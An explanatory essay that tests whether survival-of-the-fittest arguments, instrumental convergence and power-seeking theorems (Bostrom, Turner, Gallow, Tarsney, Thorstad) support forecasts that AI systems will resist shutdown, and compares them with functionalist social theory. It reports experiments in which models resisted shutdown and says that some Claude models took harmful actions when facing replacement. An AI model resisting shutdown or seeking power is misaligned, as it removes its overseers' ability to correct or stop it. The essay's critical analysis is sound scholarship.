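# When arguments about what survives justify predictions about AI behaviour

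## What a survival argument claims

A survival argument is an inference from what lasts to what will exist later. It starts from the claim that things with a certain trait are likelier than others to persist or to leave copies, and it concludes that later things of the same kind will have that trait. Biologists reason this way about organisms, and some economists about firms. The novelist Samuel Butler was already writing about the evolution of machines in 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and today the argument turns up in forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company OpenAI, warned in conversations recorded between 2016 and 2019 that natural selection would favour AI systems that put their own survival first, unless people programmed them correctly. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, take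 that remark as their starting point. A short version of the argument goes like this:

> AI systems that avoid being switched off are the ones still running, so expect AI systems to avoid being switched off.

### What the argument needs

Put so briefly, it sounds close to self-evident. Written out in steps, it rests on four premises, and any of them could be false.

1. Variation: AI systems differ in how strongly they avoid being switched off.
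2. Effect on persistence: systems that avoid it are likelier to go on running, or to leave copies, because they avoid it.
3. Carry-over: later systems resemble the ones that persisted.
4. No stronger counterforce: nothing else, such as people who look for the trait and remove it, outweighs its advantage.
5. Conclusion: later systems will avoid being switched off more than earlier ones did.

The one-sentence version states only the effect on persistence. The reader has to supply the rest.

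An invented example shows how much a survival argument's prediction depends on the assumptions the reader supplies. Suppose 100 systems are running and 10 of them resist shutdown. Each year the operators switch off half of the compliant systems but only a tenth of the resisters, then replace them with new systems. If the new systems are copies of the survivors, the resisters' share rises from 10% to about 68% in five years and about 98% in ten. If there is no carry-over, because engineers build each new batch from scratch and one new system in ten still happens to resist, the share among running systems rises to about 30% in ten years and never passes 36%. If the new systems are copies but there is also a counterforce, such as an annual inspection that removes seven in ten of the remaining resisters, their share drops below 6% in the first year and keeps falling.

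Of the argument's premises, variation is the easiest to grant for real AI systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews experiments in which models that received the same instructions differed widely in how often they resisted shutdown. Carry-over is also plausible. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that developers base their next generation of models on their most successful ones, and that rival companies imitate those. But a successor built this way inherits whatever made its predecessor successful, so it inherits a tendency to resist shutdown only if that tendency contributed to the success or was linked to something that did.

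People are the obvious candidate for a counterforce. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) says that AI systems already do a substantial and growing part of the work of designing their successors, but it expects people to decide, at least initially, which systems receive computing resources. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) also finds that people retain considerable influence over which systems get deployed, funded and replicated, but says this influence cannot guarantee anything about AI behaviour after it ends. The absence of a counterforce is therefore an assumption about a particular period, which anyone making the forecast should specify.

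### Selection, planning and design

"AI systems resist shutdown because resisting keeps them running" can mean that resistance became common because systems that resisted lasted longer. It can also mean that a system works out that staying on is useful and acts accordingly, or that an engineer built in the resistance to keep the system running. The first is a claim about selection, the second about planning and the third about design, and they need different evidence.

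Selection for a trait requires a history in which some process kept or copied certain variants in a population more than others because of that trait. It does not require foresight from anyone. A bacterium that survives an antibiotic does not plan to, but its descendants are still resistant.

Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made the planning claim prominent under the name instrumental convergence. As Thorstad reconstructs it, self-preservation is useful for a wide range of goals, so agents with those goals are likely to pursue it and therefore likely to avoid shutdown. The argument does not depend on any history, including copying or ancestry, so it could apply to the first system of its kind on its first day of operation, provided that the system had suitable goals and understood its situation.

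Design is the most ordinary of the three. Engineers routinely write server software that restarts itself after a crash, because customers want the service to stay up. The specification is enough to explain why such software keeps coming back, without a theory of evolution. Boudry and Friederich observe that design can also work through selection. Developers steer both which variants arise and which survive, and even when the variation is random, the people choosing among the variants keep the ones they want.

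One way to tell whether a system resists shutdown because of planning or selection is to change the situation. If it resists only because shutdown would interrupt its task, it should stop once it understands that the task no longer depends on its staying on. But a disposition spread by selection may persist as a habit even when it is no longer useful. Records of earlier versions also help, because selection implies that the trait became more common over a series of versions and that versions with it lasted longer.

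Writers often mix claims about selection with claims about planning. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a selection claim when he writes that some designs will spread while others perish, and a planning claim when he writes that many AI agents will preserve themselves because they cannot achieve their goals without continuing to function. Both could be true, and planning might even produce the first models that resist shutdown, which selection then acts on. But support for one claim is not necessarily support for the other. When a model resists shutdown in a laboratory test, this shows that the trait exists, and perhaps that the model can plan, but it gives no evidence that resisting ever helped a model to last.

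### Explaining a trait and predicting one

Suppose that by 2035 most AI systems resist shutdown, and someone proposes selection as the reason. They already know that the trait arose, that it carried over from one version to the next or kept reappearing, and that nothing stopped it. They still have to find out whether it spread because of its effects rather than through chance, planning or design. Someone making the forecast in 2026 knows none of these things and has to support every premise, including the premise that no new counterforce will appear.

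Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, so an adequate explanation of an event could have been used beforehand to predict it. For example, we can use Newtonian mechanics and the way a cannon was fired to explain the ball's path after the shot, and we could have used them to predict it before. Douglas's *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* recounts a series of objections to this "symmetry thesis". One came from Michael Scriven, who argued in 1959 that evolutionary biology explains rather than predicts. By the late 1960s most philosophers had abandoned the thesis.

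A standard example from that debate is a mayor who develops paresis, a brain disease that can follow untreated syphilis. The syphilis explains the paresis, but most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so no doctor could have predicted it from the syphilis alone. A survival argument can likewise explain an outcome that it could not have predicted. Resistance to shutdown might explain why one particular system is still running in 2035, even if operators had withdrawn nearly all the other systems that resisted.

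Explanations still need to be tested. Douglas does not want to revive the symmetry thesis, but she regards an explanation that generates no testable predictions as scientifically suspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* also distinguishes showing that something can be explained from actually explaining it. For example, it is easy to describe a course of events in which shutdown avoidance spreads, but the description does not show that events took that course or will.

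Sober (2001) notes in *The Two Faces of Fitness* that a trait's success is easier to predict in the short term than in the distant future. The reverse is true when looking back. A reconstructed family tree can show which trait won out over millions of years, while its advantage in any single generation may be impossible to recover. Forecasts about AI are mostly about long-run success, which is harder to predict.

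### The charge of tautology

An old objection to arguments of this kind is that "the fittest systems survive" is an empty claim, because "the fittest" just means those that survive. On this reading, the running example means only that the systems still running are still running. Evolutionary theory has faced the same objection since Herbert Spencer coined "survival of the fittest" in the 1860s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry explains that biologists have invited it by defining fitness as the number of offspring that organisms actually leave.

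The usual answer is that fitness is a disposition, like fragility. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and an organism can be fit and still die in a landslide before it breeds. On a standard version of this view, one organism is fitter than another in a given environment if it has a probability above one half of leaving more offspring. This probability exists before the outcome, so biologists can estimate it without waiting to see who survives. Bernard Kettlewell compared the death rates of dark and light peppered moths, and also placed moths of each colour on dark and pale trees to find out which ones predators could see. The second experiment gives a reason to expect dark moths to do better on sooty bark, and that expectation could have turned out wrong.

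Treating fitness as a disposition keeps the argument from being empty, but a trait has that disposition only relative to an environment. Dark moths, for example, have no advantage on clean trees. The claim that "systems that avoid shutdown are fitter" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies who switches systems off, why they do it, and what avoiding it would achieve. The claim also needs a time span. A system that evades shutdown this week may provoke its owner into withdrawing the whole product line next month, which would make evasion the fitter trait over a week but the less fit one over a year.

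Even a correct estimate of fitness can be a misleading forecast. Sober describes a population of 10 that each year has an even chance of tripling or dying out. Its expected size grows by 50% a year, reaching 33.75 after three years. By then the probability that the population has died out is 7/8, and the average is high only because there is a 1/8 chance that it has grown to 270. A trait that made an AI system either spread everywhere or disappear from the market could similarly give it a high expected number of copies, even though extinction was the most likely result.

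### How a model comes to exist and how it ends

Explaining who switches AI systems off, and why, requires knowing something about how companies make and retire them. Most of the systems discussed here are built on large language models. A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to any input.

Making a language model begins with pretraining. The model repeatedly guesses the next fragment of text in a very large collection of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct fragment more likely. People choose the text, the size of the model and the budget, but they don't decide on individual changes to the weights. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a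 person, another model, or an automatic check such as whether a program runs. Developers set the tasks and the grading rules, but the algorithm reinforces any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour the developers didn't have in mind.

People make the decisions again during evaluation. The developer's staff, sometimes with outside testers, examine what the candidate model can do and how it behaves, and they can send it back for more training or drop it. The company's management then decides whether to release it. Once the model is in service, customers choose among the available models, and software continually starts and stops copies of the chosen one. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that the cost of a single training run can be spread over millions of copies.

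Replacement is also a company decision, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, documents it on its *Model deprecations* page. Each model goes from "active" to "deprecated", when the company names a successor and a retirement date, and then to "retired", when requests to the model fail. Some models pass through a "legacy" stage on the way. Customers get at least 60 days' notice. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose full name includes a date in September 2025, was retired on 30 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 was still active in early December 2026, and its earliest possible retirement date was 9 November 2027.

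"Switched off" can refer to different events. Most often, it means the end of a single running copy. If that copy avoided shutdown, the next copy would be unchanged because it starts from the same weights. Avoiding shutdown would have a lasting effect only if the developer trained a later model on a record of it, or if the copy moved the weights to a machine outside the developer's control.

Retirement removes a whole model from service, and a model's behaviour seems to have little effect on whether this happens. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) attributes retirement to the cost and complexity of serving models to the public, which grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the same reason for retiring that model on 5 January 2026. If models are retired for this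 reason, a model gains no extra time by resisting. If conduct matters at all, resistance probably makes retirement more likely, since Anthropic describes the replacement models as safer as well as more capable. This is one company's account of its own decisions, and other developers may decide differently.

Erasing the weights would be more final, but Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. One concern behind the promise was that some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement, so resistance to shutdown did indirectly affect what persists. But selection requires a difference in persistence, and the promise covers compliant models too, so it doesn't make resistant models any more likely to persist.

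## Arguments from usefulness: instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence, the planning claim, bases its forecast on an agent's goals and needs no history of selection. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual wording. His instrumental convergence thesis joins two claims:

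1. Usefulness: across many final goals and many situations, attaining certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized".
2. Pursuit: these things are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to it. Bostrom restated the thesis almost unchanged in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the version Gallow quotes in *Instrumental Divergence*, "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents" would pursue goals that include self-preservation, keeping their final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Bostrom saw in this the outline of an argument that creating a superintelligence would by default end in existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

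### The planner in the middle

Bostrom argues that an agent with a goal that extends into the future has a reason to preserve itself, even if it places no value on its own survival. If the agent still exists later, it can often make achieving the goal more likely.

An agent can have a reason to do something and still not do it, so Bostrom's predictions also depend on the agent's intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would serve its goals and to act on that.

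Bostrom argues that an artificial mind would have a reason to preserve itself, because survival helps with whatever it cares about. His argument does not rely on evolution. He writes that it would be no surprise if an intelligent alien cared about food, injury or its offspring, since it would be a product of evolution, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

The instrumental argument predicts that an agent will preserve itself only where doing so serves its goal. Bostrom points out that software can move to another machine or copy itself exactly, so keeping one particular copy running may matter little to it compared with keeping its goal intact. An agent that expected a successor with the same goal to take over might not object to being shut down.

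For a similar reason, Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive". People with very different aims file tax returns because not filing would interfere with nearly all of those aims. But we wouldn't say they have a drive to file, since they would stop if the tax office no longer required it.

### Counting goals

The phrase "a wide range of final goals" is vague, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to make it exact in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe an environment as a finite set of states, with actions that take the agent from one state to another. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. They ask for how many reward functions an optimal policy avoids shutdown.

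For example, suppose an agent can either enter a state called Off, where it stays for good, or take a hallway to A, B or C and stay there. It cares only about which of these four states it ends up in, and there are 24 ways to rank them from best to worst. Off ranks first in 6 of the rankings, and in those cases the agent should switch itself off. In the other 18, or three-quarters, it should take the hallway. If the hallway led to 99 states instead of three, the share would be 99%.

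Turner and colleagues prove a general version. They take any reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way. If the options on one side include a relabelled copy of the options on the other, the larger side is optimal under at least as many shuffles as the smaller. They define a state's power as roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many goals. In the example, the hallway has more power than Off, and the agent goes there under most rankings.

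The figure of three-quarters depends on several assumptions:

- Equal weights. Each ranking counts once. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may in practice specify some reward functions more often than others. If developers built agents that ranked Off top half the time, the share would be one half, however many places lay beyond the hallway.
- Patience. An agent that cares only about the next state compares Off with the hallway itself, and has an even chance of preferring either. If the rewards are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the step before it, the share is 1/2 + γ/4. That is 50% for γ = 0 and close to 75% for γ near 1.
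- Control. The agent chooses among A, B and C. If a lottery chose for it, and the rewards were random as before, it would again have an even chance of preferring Off.
- Optimal action. The agent finds the best policy and follows it.

Optimal action is the least realistic of these, since trained systems are rarely optimal at anything complicated. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace it with a weaker condition called retargetability. Their example is the video game Pac-Man, where the game can end with the player being killed by a ghost, getting a cherry or getting an apple. If these endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 respectively, Pac-Man should walk into the ghost. Swapping the 10 with either of the other numbers means he should stay alive instead, so four of the six ways to assign the numbers favour survival.

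The argument works for any decision-maker whose choice can be redirected like this by changing its settings, whether or not it finds the best option. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, a device with a setting from 1 to 6 picks death at 1 and survival at every other number. The argument fails for a "stubborn" agent that walks into the ghost whatever its settings are. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, because a useful method can train a system for many different tasks. They also warn that rewards used in training don't necessarily become the trained system's goals.

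### Random desires and Russian roulette

Gallow first argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something useful, because that also depends on the risks and on what the agent would have to give up. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take time he values more and would probably fail.

He then concedes much to Bostrom and imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. Each way the world could turn out gets a score, no outcome has a higher expected score than any other, and learning some scores gives no information about the rest. When Sia makes a single choice between any two options, including staying on and shutting down, she is equally likely to prefer either.

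Gallow's result is consistent with the three-quarters in the example because it is about a single choice. The agent in the hallway will get to choose again, so it compares Off with the best of A, B and C, and the best of three random scores is likely to beat one. Gallow accepts this, and a bias towards options that allow more choices later is one of three biases he finds in randomly chosen desires. The second is towards options that leave less to chance. An uncertain option averages good and bad outcomes, so it is less likely to be the best when there are three or more options. The third, which appears in many decisions, is towards keeping present desires. Sia has this bias because a later self with different desires would make choices she likes less.

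Self-preservation is missing from the list, and Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to explain why. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round that has a 1-in-6 chance of killing her. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one plan starts with the safe option, and all the others start with playing a round. If she picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably play. This bias towards playing is weaker if she decides afresh at every stage.

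The game is contrived, because in most situations staying alive gives an agent more choices. It shows that surviving doesn't always keep more options open, but not that such cases are common. Gallow also concedes that, because his results show Sia tends to protect her desires, she may be unlikely to let people shut her down in order to change them. His objection is that a bias toward an action needn't make that action likely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

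### When one option gives more power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the thesis. Like Gallow, he assumes random goals, but he makes weaker assumptions about their distribution. He also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, although he doubts the argument that optimisation would weed out agents that don't.

On his simplest definition, an agent has more power in one position than in another if it could bring about everything it could in the other, and something else. He proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the position with more power. If the extra ability would let the agent do better whatever its goals were, it will choose that position with probability 1.

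Survival roughly fits this definition. The only prospect for a destroyed agent is whatever happens without it. A surviving agent can get about the same prospect by doing nothing, and it has others too. Gallow's roulette game is compatible with this, because the agent in that game gives up certain survival for a chance of more options. Tarsney likewise finds that agents may take risks to reach a more powerful position. Gallow objects that some accounts of power make such results true by definition, and Tarsney gives this finding as one reason why his are not.

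Real options are seldom so easy to compare. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster should rule out the disaster, since that guarantees a good result, while the other option would give it only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that cares about only one outcome should raise that outcome's probability, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. We can't say which option random agents will tend to choose without knowing which sort of agent is more likely. Tarsney uses a general form of this case to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict random agents' choices.

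He expects the thesis to be more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No agent of the kind he describes would prefer any other position, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. He thinks the thesis may be of little use for predicting behaviour in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other good things.

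Even absolute power, in this sense, need not reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each could get any topping by asking for it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. One agent's power has to reduce another's only when the agents want different things and won't give way.

### The strength the risk argument needs

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that he thinks writers on AI risk conflate. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but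 he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He does not deny that power is useful, but the argument that AI will seize power depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and he finds no good argument for that claim.

He objects that the theorems of Turner and colleagues are mainly about avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that the result extends to gathering resources at other agents' expense. This limitation matters for predictions of catastrophe, but not for the narrower prediction that AI systems will resist shutdown.

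His other objections to the theorems do affect that prediction. One is a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which developers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. In the earlier example, replacing Off with nine such states would make 12 resting places, and the best one would be in Dreamland under three-quarters of the rankings. If the counting argument is sound, most agents will enter Dreamland, and the problem has an easy solution. If a sophisticated agent would instead see the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states was a poor guide to its choices. A defender might reply that most real goals concern the outside world, where a system can usually make more of a difference by staying on. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about which goals AI systems will have, and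 counting states doesn't support it.

Thorstad also objects to giving equal weight to every way of assigning values. He values helping an old lady across the road and strongly disvalues robbing her. Swapping those values gives a person who would rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to the list gives many more people who would harm her. That doesn't show he nearly became one of them, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. He thinks training would not assign values at random either, if the AI system can learn values and has reasonably good training data.

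Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Tarsney argues that the case for concern requires less than Thorstad asks. If agents tend to seek power by default, it is enough that developers would find it hard to be confident, before release, that training has removed the tendency. He writes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about".

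The disagreement therefore depends on how closely training resembles a random draw of goals. Thorstad gives little evidence that it doesn't. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But what a model says about an imagined case is weak evidence of what it would do if it had the task and the means. On the other side, Tarsney says he has given no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be anything close to random, and that he is unsure how hard alignment will be.

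### Dangerous plans and the agents that choose them

Some people argue from plans instead of goals. They claim that most plans that would achieve some enormously difficult feat of technology would be deadly to carry out, whoever did it and for whatever reason, so a plan picked at random from them would probably be deadly. Turner, the lead researcher on the theorems, has since argued that this is a different thesis from instrumental convergence, in which "most" refers to goals rather than successful plans. He also argues that both theses depend on what he calls AI psychology, meaning anything that affects how a system arrives at its next action.

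Turner argues that the outside world determines which plans would work and how much success an agent would have to give up to stay safe, but not whether the agent gives it up. A system that keeps searching until it finds a harmless plan, and accepts a greater chance of failure, faces the same set of plans as one that takes whatever works best. Turner allows one exception, for tasks that nobody could accomplish safely, where the danger lies in the task itself. The 2022 theorems also depend on the agent, since they do not apply to the stubborn Pac-Man.

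A defender can answer that the assumption about psychology may be very weak. If an open door connects two equal tanks of gas, anyone can predict that closing it will not leave 55% of the molecules on one side. A device that tracked every molecule and worked the door accordingly could in principle produce that split, but no ordinary way of closing the door would. If deadly plans outnumbered safe ones as heavily as near-even arrangements of the molecules outnumber uneven ones, almost any ordinary way of choosing a successful plan would lead to a deadly one. The comparison holds only if AI systems choose plans without much regard to safety. Developers train them to take safety into account, so whether the training works matters more than the proportion of plans that are deadly.

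Turner and Tadepalli describe a case in which a learning algorithm failed to learn a useful action. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts in a room with a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. Whenever swords are worth more than keys, the player does better by leaving the first room. But DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, did not explore well enough to train a player that left the room, and no choice of values for the items would have changed that. Turner and Tadepalli expect a later algorithm, Go-Explore, to respond to changes in those values, because it explores much better. Leaving is equally useful with either algorithm, but the player learns to leave only if the training process can discover that leaving is useful. A survival argument likewise needs a process that keeps or copies systems because they resist shutdown.

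## Functional explanation in social theory and the demand for a feedback mechanism

For much of the twentieth century, social scientists argued about whether usefulness can explain anything without a feedback mechanism. Many anthropologists and sociologists explained customs by the good they did for a society, and critics asked how those good effects could be the reason people had the customs. Such accounts are functional explanations, which explain why something exists or persists by citing its effects. A survival argument about AI has the same form when it explains resistance to shutdown by what resisting achieves.

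### Magic on the open sea

Bronisław Malinowski, an anthropologist who lived in the Trobriand Islands near New Guinea during the First World War, noticed that the islanders used magic for one kind of fishing but not another. They used none in the sheltered lagoon, where they could catch fish safely and reliably by poisoning the water. For fishing on the open sea, where crews could drown or come home with nothing, they had elaborate magical rituals. Malinowski concluded that magic helped people cope with their fear of what they couldn't control.

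He went on to claim that every custom in every society performs some vital function and is an indispensable part of the whole. A. R. Radcliffe-Brown, the other leading functionalist in British anthropology, looked for functions in the life of the group and thought rituals maintained the shared feelings that hold a society together. He also suspected that Malinowski had the psychology backwards. A fisherman who believes in a ritual may worry that he performed it wrongly, a worry he would not have without the ritual.

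The American sociologist Robert K. Merton revised functionalism in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1949). He called the effects that people intend and recognise "manifest functions", and those they neither intend nor recognise "latent functions". One of his examples was the rain ceremonies of the Hopi, a Native American people. The ceremonies gather scattered members of the group and so may strengthen its unity, even though they don't bring rain. Merton rejected Malinowski's claim that customs are indispensable, because a different custom could often serve the same function. He called such substitutes "functional equivalents".

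### What follows from a need

In 1959 Carl Hempel, whose symmetry thesis treated explanation and prediction as logically alike, asked whether a trait's function implies that the trait is there. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, quotes his outline of the reasoning. Applied to fishing magic, it goes like this:

1. Trobriand crews cope adequately with fishing at sea.
2. They can cope only if something controls their fear.
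3. Magic would control their fear.
4. Therefore they practise magic.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the need to control fear implies only that something controls it, and prayer, drink or a safer boat might work equally well. Changing the third premise to "only magic would control their fear" makes the argument valid, but premises like that are usually false. Even a heart isn't strictly necessary for circulation, since surgeons can use an artificial pump.

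Ernest Nagel, another philosopher of science, defended the stronger premise with the example of chlorophyll, which as far as anyone knew was necessary for photosynthesis in green plants. A defender could extend this to hearts by adding "in normal circumstances". Cummins replies that his left kidney has the function of removing waste from his blood, but his right kidney would normally be enough on its own, so we can't infer from his clean blood that he has a left kidney.

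Forecasts about AI can go wrong in the same way. A company that sells access to a model needs the service to stay available. Backup machines, automatic restarts and a model that resists shutdown might all help, so we can't predict from the need alone which of them to expect.

An anthropologist can observe that the crews are coping today, but to make a forecast she has to assume that they will still be coping next year. That assumption can be wrong, because firms go bankrupt and societies collapse when nothing meets their needs. Hempel concluded that a functional prediction also requires evidence that the system regulates itself, meaning that, within stated limits, it responds to a disturbance by developing something that corrects it.

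Cummins thinks functional explanations have another problem besides functional equivalents. We can work out a building's height from its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. He argues that circulation likewise doesn't explain why vertebrates have hearts. In his view, a thing's function explains its presence only if someone put it there for that purpose. He imagines villagers who have told the time for centuries by what looks like an ancient sundial. If the upright part is a fragment of a ruined building that fell into place by chance, it isn't there because it tells the time.

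But the stone's usefulness might explain why it is still there, if the villagers cleared away the rest of the rubble and left that stone because they used it. Natural selection can make the heart's effects part of the explanation for hearts in a similar way, because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, who inherited such hearts. *Functional explanation and the problem of functional equivalence* argues that Hempel's problem affects even explanations based on selection, since a trait's function doesn't explain why that trait became common rather than another that would have done the same job. Someone making a survival argument therefore has to say which alternatives were available.

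### A loop from effect to cause

Arthur Stinchcombe, an American sociologist, argued in 1968 that functional explanations are causal explanations with an unusual structure. On his definition, which appears in notes from a seminar taught by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation* (2004), a behaviour has a functional explanation if its consequences are essential elements of its causes. Stinchcombe used Malinowski's case, and his loop has these steps:

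1. Danger at sea makes the crew afraid.
2. Fear leads the crew to perform rituals. Stinchcombe calls this the "reverse causal link".
3. The rituals reduce the fear.
4. If the danger grows, fear begins to rise, and the crew performs more rituals.

Some invented numbers show how the loop behaves. Let T be the danger, H the crew's fear and S the amount of ritual, and suppose that H = T − 3S and S = 3H. Then H = T/10 and S = 3T/10. When danger is 10, fear settles at 1 and ritual at 3, and when danger is 20, they settle at 2 and 6. Without ritual, fear would be 10 and 20. An observer might see that crews facing very different dangers are almost equally calm, and wrongly conclude that the rituals do nothing.

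The equations also show that this loop is incomplete. Suppose the rituals had no calming effect, so that H = T. When danger is 10, fear would stay at 10 and the crew would perform 30 units of ritual instead of 3. The loop explains why frightened crews perform rituals, but the calming effect isn't what keeps the rituals going. Similarly, a thermostat connected to a lamp instead of a heater keeps the lamp on all night because the room stays cold.

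The loop still needs a process that favours responses that work. For example, crews might repeat whatever made them feel better, or copy other crews that stayed calm and came home. Stinchcombe thought that many social, psychological and biological processes could link effects back to causes.

He also suggested that unrecognised effects may help explain a practice when people give erratic and unconvincing reasons for it, and it continues even when those reasons don't apply. Some islanders might say that they perform a ritual to please the gods, and others that it helps them find a partner. Wright points out that the ritual could result from all these motives together. But if it stays the same for generations while the motives keep changing, he thinks something else must explain its stability.

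People can easily mistake an effect for a feedback loop. One of Wright's students cited an advertisement claiming that children who eat breakfast do better at school. Even if true, this tells us only what breakfast does. To explain why children eat breakfast by its effect on their schoolwork, we would have to show that doing well at school leads them to eat breakfast more often, perhaps because their parents notice the better marks.

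### Elster's conditions

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster thought that most functional explanations in social science lacked any such path from effect back to cause. In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983) he set out five conditions for explaining a practice X by its function Y for a group Z:

1. Y is an effect of X.
2. Y is beneficial for Z.
3. The people who produce X don't intend Y.
4. The members of Z don't recognise Y, or at least don't recognise that X causes it.
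5. Y maintains X through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

Merton's account of the Hopi ceremonies could meet the first four conditions. Suppose the ceremonies do unite the group, the group is better off for it, and people take part to bring rain without noticing any effect on unity. We still don't know how unity keeps the ceremonies going. Perhaps groups without ceremonies broke up and their members joined groups that had them. That would complete the feedback loop, but someone would have to find evidence that those groups existed.

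Market competition offers a simple hypothetical case that meets the demand for a feedback mechanism. Suppose bakers set their prices by habit, using inherited rules of thumb, and one rule happens to bring in more profit. The bakers who use it don't know why they do well. They open new branches, which use the same rule, while less profitable bakeries close. The rule becomes more common because of its effect on profit. Elster had no objection to explanations of this form, though real markets may not work this way.

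Elster's third and fourth conditions exclude deliberate choice. Wright notes that Stinchcombe counted explanations that appeal to expected effects as functional, while Elster reserved the term for those that appeal to actual effects. By Elster's standard, if an AI company keeps a model because managers like how it behaves, the explanation for the behaviour is intentional rather than functional. This distinction matters less for a forecast than the feedback loop does, since a trait can spread whether or not anyone intends it. But a forecaster should know whether people are choosing the trait, because people can change their minds.

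Elster's demand for a feedback loop also guards against explanations that fit any evidence. A Marxist could otherwise say that a law helping one employer serves that capitalist's interests, that a law restraining employers serves the capitalist class, which may have to curb individual greed, and that a law hurting the whole class protects the legitimacy of capitalism. No law could count as evidence against such a theory.

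### Cohen's consequence laws

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought Marx's theory of history depended on functional explanations, replied that we can know that a trait exists because of its effects before we know the mechanism. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) he defended the claim that societies have the economic structures they do because those structures promote the growth of their productive powers. He based such explanations on what he called consequence laws, which have the simplified form "whenever A would produce B, A comes about".

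On this account, the cause of A is the fact, already true before A occurs, that A would produce B. B itself comes after A, so it can't be the cause. In the fishing example, the fact is that rituals would calm these crews, and the law is that crews adopt rituals wherever rituals would calm them. *Two Qualms about Functionalist Marxism* (1990) argues that explanations can't have this structure, and that even if they could, they would do little to clarify the causes in Marx's theory.

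Cohen took biology before Darwin as his model. Naturalists could have had good reason to believe that giraffes had long necks because long necks helped them feed, even before Darwin supplied a mechanism to explain how the neck's usefulness led to its existence.

To confirm a consequence law, Cohen would look for parallel cases, including ones that could contradict it. For example, researchers would need to compare villages where rituals would calm people with villages where they wouldn't. If the law holds, rituals should be rarer in the second group.

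Elster objected that a common cause could produce this pattern. Imagine 100 villages, half of which fish in dangerous water and half in safe water. Rituals would calm the crews in 40 of the dangerous-water villages and 10 of the safe-water ones. Suppose danger alone determines how common rituals are, so that 80% of the dangerous-water villages and 20% of the safe-water ones have them, whether or not they would calm anyone. Rituals then exist in 34 of the 50 villages where they would calm the crews, and in only 16 of the 50 where they wouldn't. The law seems to hold, although the calming effect does not help cause the rituals.

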